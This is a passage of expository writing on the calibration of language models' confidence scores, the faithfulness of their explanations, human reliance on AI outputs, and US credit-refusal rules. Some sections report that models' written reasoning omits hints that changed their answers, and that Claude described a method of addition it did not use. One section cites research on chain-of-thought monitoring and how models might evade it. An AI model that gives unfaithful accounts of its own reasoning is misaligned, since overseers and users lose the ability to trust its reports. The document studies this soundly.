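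The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, its *stated confidence*. The model writes "90%" token by token, like the rest of its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works even with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, but warns that the number may partly reflect the wording of the request. A typical failure is that the model gives a high number whatever the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

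### Before and after post-training

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then *post-train* it to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. Its confidence can change considerably between these stages.

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had not been post-trained, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the large models' token probabilities were well calibrated. Each answer in this format is a single token, so different wordings of the same answer don't compete for probability. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

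OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two calibration curves for part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers generally matched the share that were correct, but after post-training they matched significantly less well. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used. Post-training therefore made the model's probabilities a worse justification for its answers, apparently without making the answers less accurate.

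Kadavath and colleagues suggest that training with rewards can make a model poorly calibrated because it tends to concentrate probability on the responses that receive the most reward. Suppose the model gives the best of four options a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time on such questions. If training raises this probability to 0.99, the model chooses the same option and is still right 70% of the time. When they tested a model trained this way, setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three sets of questions. They add that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

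*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem in a model newer than GPT-4. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was significantly overconfident after training on people's preferences between responses. Further training improved its calibration. But calibration becomes more difficult to maintain when developers train a model harder for performance, so the study adds the calibration error to the training penalty.

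### How well stated confidence matches accuracy in 2026

In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private questions with four options each, and had them state the probability that their answer was correct. They used the *Brier score*, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% gets 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Suppose its true chance of being right is q. Its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so overstating or understating its confidence makes the expected score worse. A model that guesses at random and states 25% every time scores 0.1875.

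Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 each (lower is better). Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score they would have expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Nearly all the probabilities it stated were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Opus 4.6 stated probabilities across the whole range, and its answers were more often right when it stated a higher one. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and a Brier score of 0.105.

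ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but it also rewards discrimination. The lender's model that gave every applicant 0.80 was perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.16, well behind Opus 4.6. The ranking therefore shows which models' stated confidence was most useful overall on these questions, and only partly which were best calibrated.

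Calibration also varied with the kind of question. One category asked about facts that a model should have no way of finding out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models mostly stated 25% confidence on these, as they should if they were guessing, but they were right far more often than that. The volunteer was right 28% of the time. The models were therefore underconfident, and the questions were probably easier to guess than their author intended. Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but it was severely overconfident on questions about moving objects and the exact wording of well-known books.

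Even a more recent model can state nearly the same confidence for almost all its answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question answering and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. In a harder version that buried the evidence, it gave 118 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.4% and an accuracy of 81.4%. Only five answers had a lower score, and one of those was right. A user could correct for the gap of 16 or 17 points, but would still have almost no way to tell from the scores which answers were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 showed more separation between its confidence levels.

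Models with similar average calibration error can also differ at the top of the confidence scale, where users are most likely to rely on an answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. In the highest confidence band, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Opus 4.5 filled only 41% of the gaps correctly, but its confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers to discard.

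Models can also estimate their chances before attempting a problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and assign a probability to each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its scores separated the conjectures it resolved from the rest with an AUC of 0.714. This is a moderate result, but the test was hard because the model had already left out conjectures it rated below 50%.

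### Training models to give better confidence scores

Direct training can improve a model's confidence scores, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a language model and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the score was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.864. When the same model had to complete passages of text, the score was very poorly calibrated and its AUC was only 0.606. Including that task in the training raised the AUC to 0.853.

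This score also changed with evidence. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. The score rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state a confidence based on how much its own sampled answers agree. The preregistered experiment failed. A modified version worked, but it was designed after the first results were known, so its success is weaker evidence until someone repeats it. Even if the method works, a model trained this way could state high confidence in errors it makes consistently, because its samples would agree on those too.

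### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might base its stated confidence on the signal that led it to choose the answer, much as a classifier's score comes from the same logits as its label. Or it might evaluate the answer separately after writing it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) investigated these two possibilities, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

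Kumaran and colleagues gave a language model a question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a space for its confidence. At every token, a language model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that can depend only on the text up to that point, so the state at the line break can't depend on anything after it. They altered the states at different positions and measured how the stated confidence changed.

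Pushing the model's state at the line break in a direction typical of confident answers raised the stated confidence, and pushing it the other way lowered it. The same change just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect. Replacing the state at the line break in a high-confidence question with the state from a low-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping states between two questions with similar confidence caused no such shift.

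They then blocked the flow of information between positions. When the position where the model writes its confidence could no longer draw directly on the question and answer, the stated confidence changed no more than in a control test. When it could no longer draw on the line break after the answer, the number changed in about 21% of cases. So the model seems to evaluate the answer just after giving it, store the result at the line break, and retrieve it when it states a number.

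This evaluation is also more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is a separate judgment of how well the answer fits the question. Because it does not describe the process that chose the answer, it cannot explain that choice, even if it is a good reason to accept the answer.

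Although the stated confidence is a separate judgment, it was not more reliable than the average token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.71 versus 0.75). The main experiments were limited to short answers and prevented the model from reasoning in writing. In Magistral, which does reason in writing before it answers, information about confidence was also spread over the reasoning, and disturbing the line break alone had little effect. Most of the interventions changed the stated confidence only partly, so other mechanisms may contribute.

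Other research from 2026 suggests why a model can state an inaccurate confidence score even when it contains better information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a study by Miao and Ungar, which found that a model's internal signals for how likely it is to be right and for its stated confidence point in unrelated directions, so the first can change without affecting the second. The paper also describes a study that identified specific parts of a model that raise the stated confidence of wrong answers.

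### How Claude added 36 and 59

Written reasons raise the same question as stated confidence, and a simple sum is the clearest example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, while a parallel path computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95.

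When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. This is an excellent justification, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95 without trusting the model. But it is a false explanation, because the model did not get 95 that way. It had probably learned to describe addition from texts that teach it, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever method predicted the right digits.

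The difference would matter to someone who wanted to know what else the model can add. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a user who relied on the description would expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers as easily as two-digit ones. Combining an estimate with a memorised last digit may not work for longer numbers, so the user would have to test them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

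Claude wrote that description after giving its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a *chain of thought*, is a better candidate for an explanation because it can influence the answer, but it can still leave out something that affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

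Someone reading this reasoning would see an argument for the chosen option and no sign that the model would have chosen another without the hint. The experiment resembles the tests that changed the background behind a bird or deleted a word. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may omit more or less. The rates also cover only hints that the researchers inserted, so they don't measure how often models leave out ordinary influences.

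The best reply is that these questions were easy enough for the models to use the hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that is part of the computation. A model can do only a limited amount of work before it writes each token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. In a long multiplication, for instance, it may write several partial products and then add them. If changing one of these products changes the final answer accordingly, the model used the written line to get its answer.

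The reply is convincing for tasks of that kind, but it doesn't show that every chain of thought is an explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites evidence that models sometimes reach an answer before they have written much of their reasoning, and that they may or may not use the intermediate text. Whether they use it has to be tested for each task. Even when a model does compute its answer through the written steps, those steps explain the answer only partly, because each intermediate result, such as the sum of 36 + 59 within a longer calculation, comes from internal work that the text doesn't describe.

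### Evidence for a prediction, a rationale and an explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* is about language models that account for people's choices, but its distinctions also help with models' accounts of their own answers. Suppose a model predicts that a person will turn down a gamble and gives the reason that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Correct predictions for new people and new gambles would be evidence that the model can predict choices. If psychologists found the reason plausible and well put, that would be evidence that it can write good rationales.

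Neither result shows that dislike of losses caused the choice. The person may have been avoiding risk in general, or may have noticed only the largest number. Researchers could test the explanation by presenting the same gamble as a gain rather than a loss, or by using pairs of gambles for which the competing explanations predict different choices. They should also run the test on a weaker program that sees only the predicted choice and invents a reason for it. If that program does just as well, the test can't distinguish an explanation from a rationalisation.

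The paper adds that a model's reasoning could be faithful to its own computation and still be wrong about the person. The model might have predicted the refusal from a rule about losses while the person was thinking about something else. A model's account of its own answer only has to match the computation, which makes the task simpler in principle. But it still takes separate evidence to show that the answer is correct, that the stated method is sound, and that the model used that method. A calculator can confirm that 95 is correct, and a teacher can confirm that carrying the one is a sound way to reach it. Researchers had to trace the computation inside Claude to discover that it had used a different method.

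## Whether confidence scores help people rely on a model correctly

Even a well-calibrated confidence score is useful only if people act on it sensibly. A loan officer may ignore the score, read too much into it, or follow it on an application where her own judgment was better. Researchers study this by giving people a task, a model's predictions and different kinds of supporting information, and recording what they decide.

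### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Trust* is an attitude towards a model, and *reliance* is acting on its output. A loan officer who distrusts the model may follow it because her manager insists, and one who trusts it may still check every application. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

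Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing choices. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did both in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. For each claim, participants chose whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research, and at the end they rated statements about trusting the system. Those who reported more trust used the verdict more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. (The paper also gives negative correlations between trust and use of the verdict within each of its three groups. Their average, −0.29, is exactly the correlation it reports between trust and use of the evidence, so they probably belong to that result.)

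Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured reliance in two ways. The *switch percentage* is how often people gave up their own answer for the model's when the two differed. The *agreement percentage* is how often their final answer matched the model's, including every case where they would have given that answer anyway. The paper describes both as measures of trust, although they record behaviour.

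Someone who always defers to the model scores 100% on both measures, however often it is wrong. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to separate the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report how often people accepted the AI's correct answers and how often they *recovered* from its wrong ones by choosing the correct answer instead. Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% on acceptance and 0% on recovery. Recovery takes skill as well as suspicion, because a person who rejects a wrong answer must then choose the correct one. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, asking for more research was enough.

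### When a score can raise joint accuracy

Suppose the lender's model is right on 95% of the applications in the half it is more confident about and on 65% of the rest, which makes 80% overall. The loan officer accepts its predictions in the high-confidence half and decides the other half herself. If she is right on 75% of those, the total rises to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%

If she is right on only 60% of them, it falls to 77.5%. In general,

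change in accuracy = share of cases she takes over × (her accuracy on them − the model's accuracy on them)

She therefore has to beat the model's 65% accuracy on the applications she takes over. Her accuracy on the others doesn't matter, because she never decides them.

The scores help her choose which applications to decide herself. Suppose she would be right on 75% of the low-confidence half and 85% of the high-confidence half, which makes her as accurate overall as the model. If she took over half of the applications at random, total accuracy would stay at 80%. Taking over the low-confidence half instead raises it to 85%.

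The gain depends on the score's discrimination, since she would have no reason to choose between the halves if the model were equally accurate in both. Calibration lets her compare the model's chance of being right with her own. If a group of applications has a calibrated score of 65%, she can rely on the model when she expects to do worse than that herself. This requires a fair idea of her own accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) suggests that people have at least a rough one. Its participants were more often right when they felt more confident, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals.

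### A score that changed reliance but not accuracy

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 72 people recruited online predicted whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than that. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, received information from a model, and chose whose answer to keep. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

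Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. Participants who didn't see the figures relied on the model about equally often at every level of confidence. Seeing the figures made people choose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. This shifted reliance towards the cases where the model was more likely to be right.

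Yet the accuracy of the final answers did not differ significantly between people who saw the scores and people who didn't. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model would have been right on 84% of ordinary cases, but the researchers had deliberately included many difficult ones. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. By the formula above, people therefore lost accuracy on average whenever they decided a group of cases themselves. When the model was very confident, most people already agreed with it, so the extra switching changed few answers.

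Some participants decided whether to delegate a case without seeing the model's prediction, and the scores shifted their reliance in the same way. Others knew the person's marital status, which the model lacked. Knowing it made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model, but this was a weak test of what an expert's extra knowledge could add, because the model without marital status was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases, only one percentage point worse than the full model.

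### What people learn from results

People also judge a model by how often they have seen it succeed. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the effects of a model's stated accuracy, the accuracy people observed and its confidence in each prediction. Two later papers summarise the results slightly differently. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) says that confidence had minimal impact on trust, while stated and observed accuracy had more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) says that stated confidence did influence whether people believed an answer, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

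People can be slow to act on a model's record. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed trivia teams that could switch off an AI teammate for the rest of a game if it kept answering wrongly. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team switched it off. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. But 73% of the decisions to switch one off came later than was best in hindsight, often after the team had already lost points because of it.

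Nizri and colleagues tested whether better calibration changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw a model's probability of rain for each of 20 days, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In another, 175 people played loan officers. For each of 20 applications, they rated how likely they were to approve it, saw the model's probability of repayment, and could revise their rating before learning the outcome. They earned bonuses for good decisions and lost money for bad ones. Participants in both experiments also rated their trust in the model.

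Correcting the model's scores cut the expected calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain predictions and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loan predictions, but it did not change people's trust or how closely their actions followed the predictions. However, no participant could have seen enough outcomes to notice the original errors. In a sample of 20 predictions from a model that is right 80% of the time, the share of correct predictions typically varies by about 9 percentage points by chance.

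The researchers then changed the displayed numbers to allow for how people perceive probabilities. According to *prospect theory*, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The theory describes the perceived probability by

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for the United States, people treat a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%, and a displayed 10% as if it were about 17%. To correct for this, the system displays 90% or slightly more when the calibrated probability is 79%, so that the user acts as though it were 79%.

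In both experiments, people's actions correlated more strongly with the predictions when these were both calibrated and corrected in this way than when they were only calibrated. People's stated trust still didn't change, so a questionnaire would have missed the effect. Another group saw numbers similar to the corrected ones but unrelated to the outcomes. This group followed the numbers significantly less, so they evidently noticed that the model was useless.

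But following a model more closely only shows greater reliance on it, and the study doesn't report whether the correction improved decisions. People may also find it easier to react differently to more extreme numbers, which could by itself raise the correlation. And because the corrected display is no longer calibrated, a user who takes 90% literally, or uses it to calculate the expected loss on a loan, will be misled.

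In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a misleading score themselves. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had judged most common and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was roughly in line with its accuracy, too high, too low, or reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong.

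| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation that resembles temperature scaling. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the probability that the participant believes the AI is right, then

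ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here w measures how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence, and b raises or lowers her belief regardless of the score. Both change after each trial according to how wrong she was. At the start, participants treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated a displayed 50% as about 13%, and those with the underconfident AI treated it as about 92%.

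Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed. On average, those who failed with reversed scores came to ignore the score rather than keep believing that high confidence was a good sign.

The experiment shows that people can compensate for poor calibration when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well and people see the correct answer immediately. These scores separated them extremely well, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Experience would help less with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated nearly the same confidence for almost all its answers. Participants also had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether people learn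 when to overrule it.

### Scores compared with explanations

Zhang and colleagues tested an explanation on the same income task. They compared nine people who saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had raised or lowered the prediction with nine who had seen the confidence score and nine who had seen neither. People with the chart relied on the model about equally whether or not it was confident, as did those who had seen neither. The score affected reliance significantly more than the chart did, but neither significantly improved accuracy. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of the chart.

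In principle, the chart contained much the same information as the score, because the model is unsure when the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel. But participants would have had to add up the bars to see this, and the researchers suspect that participants instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status was a sensible reason to predict a high income, and it would often appear as one however confident the model was. The pictures of wolves and huskies had exposed an obvious flaw in a classifier, but this model may have had no such flaw for the chart to reveal.

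Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with written explanations in two further tasks. In one, 100 people each solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Everyone who had AI help saw six correct answers and four incorrect ones. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, while those who saw the AI's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, depending on what else they saw. People who also saw the AI's probabilities for every option scored highest, but not significantly higher than those who saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the image or the answer alone.

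People who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's explanation. This difference was also not statistically significant. The two groups saw answers from different models, so the difference may not be entirely due to the format.

People could have got more out of the probabilities than they did. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was far enough above the second, and the person's answer had been used otherwise, as in the lender example. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%, mainly because people had rejected many correct answers that the AI was confident about. This calculation was done afterwards on the same participants' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

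In the other task, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six out of ten. The last row below is calculated for someone who accepts every answer the AI gives.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
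| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| (Accepting everything) | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Here people who saw the language model's explanation were clearly more accurate than people who saw the probabilities, by 25.5 percentage points. People who saw the probabilities would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, one of which is probably a copying error, so the result for recovery is less certain. The table doesn't show why the experts' explanations helped less, since the texts may have differed in length, style and detail.

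An LSAT "explanation" is a justification, since it argues for an answer. This may be what the user needs for a logic question. She can check each step of the argument against the question and find any that don't follow, which she can't do with a probability of 70%.

The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues tested what explanations add to a score. Participants saw a language model's verdict on eight claims, each with a certainty percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the uncertainty, such as which parts of the evidence conflicted. A control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. The three groups used the verdict in 57.8%, 51.8% and 54.2% of cases respectively, with no significant difference between them. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

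Participants were fairly good at telling these apart, probably because they could read the evidence. Two source documents were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the certainty percentage in only 31%. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have saved people some reading without changing their decisions much.

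The certainty percentage still affected how often people relied on the system's verdict. They used the verdict in 62.6% of the high-certainty cases and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that it was equally likely to be wrong in both. The percentage was also easy to misread. The system judged one claim, about windmills, to be false with 31% certainty. That figure came from a measure of how evenly the model had divided its probability between "true" and "false", but a user who read it as a probability would conclude that the claim was more likely to be true.

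Experts may pay even less attention to scores. In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, confidence only weakly predicted whether a team switched. When teams revised their answers, they most often followed agreement with the AI systems (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%). They followed explanations in 4.4% of cases and confidence scores in 2.2%, and teams that followed the scores were right only 52.3% of the time.

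One problem was that the scores came from different systems, so they would be comparable only if someone had calibrated both systems on the same kind of question. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%.

Teams were 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer when the explanation referred to specific clues in the question. On one question, one system agreed with the team at 95% confidence, and the other disagreed at 80%. The team correctly sided with the second because it cited the question's text. But the researchers didn't assign explanations or scores at random, so systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

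### Why the results differ

A reason's usefulness depends on whether the user can check it. Trivia players could compare a cited clue with the question. People who saw the income chart could judge whether marital status was a plausible reason, but not whether the model had given it the right weight. Describing a visual pattern in words may make it harder to check, which would explain why written explanations helped with logic questions but not with puzzles.

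How much better the model is than its users also matters, because a large gap can make almost any display look helpful. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts. They were right 51% of the time, and the model 87%. Explanations and accuracy figures improved people's decisions by making them accept more of the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. When the model is that much better than its users, the most convincing display will usually produce the best results, even if it doesn't help anyone spot an error.

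Joint accuracy also depends on whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a lender's model is unsure about 100 applications, and the model and the loan officer are each right on 65 of them. If they are right on the same 65, combining their answers can't improve on that. If they are both right on 50, each alone is right on another 15, and both are wrong on 20, then picking the right answer whenever they disagree would get 80. The loan officer can't use the model's score to make that choice, because she is no more accurate than the model on these applications as a group, so she has to know something about the individual applications.

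The income task was close to the first case, because participants had little information that the model lacked. The writers of the trivia questions aimed for the second case, with questions on which people and AI systems would have different weaknesses. The teams' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI answer 59.4%, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Since the scores played such a small part, most of this gain must have come from the players' knowledge and from comparing several answers.

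In the experiments where people learned to interpret a confidence score, they saw the correct answer within seconds. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. She therefore has far less chance than the people watching coloured dots to discover that predictions scored at 90% are right only 75% of the time, so it matters more that the lender calibrates the score before she sees it.

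### Explanations without content and confident wording

People can also respond to a justification that contains no useful information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with 30 people and a prototype that recommended food. Some participants received real explanations, some received explanations with no real information, and some received none. Participants reported similar levels of trust with the empty explanations and the real ones. The experiment was small and measured what people said, so it doesn't show that empty explanations would make them rely on the recommendations more.

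The control group in Warren and colleagues' study read an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the certainty percentage, yet they rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7 on average. People who read a real explanation of the verdict rated theirs at 5.12. The difference was significant, but small given that the control group's text contained no reasons.

An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, stayed about the same after the AI's answer (3.66 and 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

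In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

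Cautious wording helps only if it appears with the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues report that in a study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. Such phrases can reduce over-reliance by making people rely on the model less in general, so people also reject more correct answers.

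Poelitz and colleagues tested better-placed cautions with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, and judged whether the AI had chosen the right one. With only the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right from wrong. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to messages about wrong placements. With these changes, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

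But the researchers knew which placements were wrong, information that an AI normally lacks. The model's own uncertainty barely separated right from wrong placements (AUC about 0.55), and when the researchers based the doubts on it, people deferred to the doubts without making better decisions.

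## When law and ethics require reasons and not a score

The experiments on reliance studied people who use predictions, but the person a prediction is about may need something else. A loan officer wants to know whether to accept the prediction, while a refused applicant may want to know whether the lender had her details right, what she could change, and whether she was treated fairly.

An applicant earns 30,000 a year, has saved 2,000, and has spent one year in her current job and four years at her address. The lender scores her with the four-feature logistic regression from the example of Biran and McKeown's method. The model adds 0.5 to the logit for every 10,000 of income or savings, 0.3 for every year in the job and 0.1 for every year at the address, then subtracts 2. Her logit is 0.3, which gives a 57% probability of repaying. The lender approves only applicants above 80%, so it rejects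 her.

| Feature | Her contribution | Average among applicants who only just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Years in current job | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Savings | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Years at address | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

A lender rejects a loan applicant whose score gives her a 57% chance of repaying. If the score is calibrated, about 43 in 100 applicants with that score would default, so the lender has grounds for its prediction. But she learns from the score only that she fell below the lender's cutoff.

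### Specific reasons under US law

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Its section on refusals, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses her, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the rule expressly makes failure to reach a qualifying score an insufficient reason. A letter that gave only the 57% and the 80% would therefore break the rule, however well calibrated the score was.

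The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. In the terms used so far, the reasons must be faithful. The lender must name a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repayment. But the lender doesn't have to tell her how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

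Regulation B thus requires a brief, partial explanation but not a justification. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" learns which factor counted but not why it should, much like someone reading the expert system's printout about moving house.

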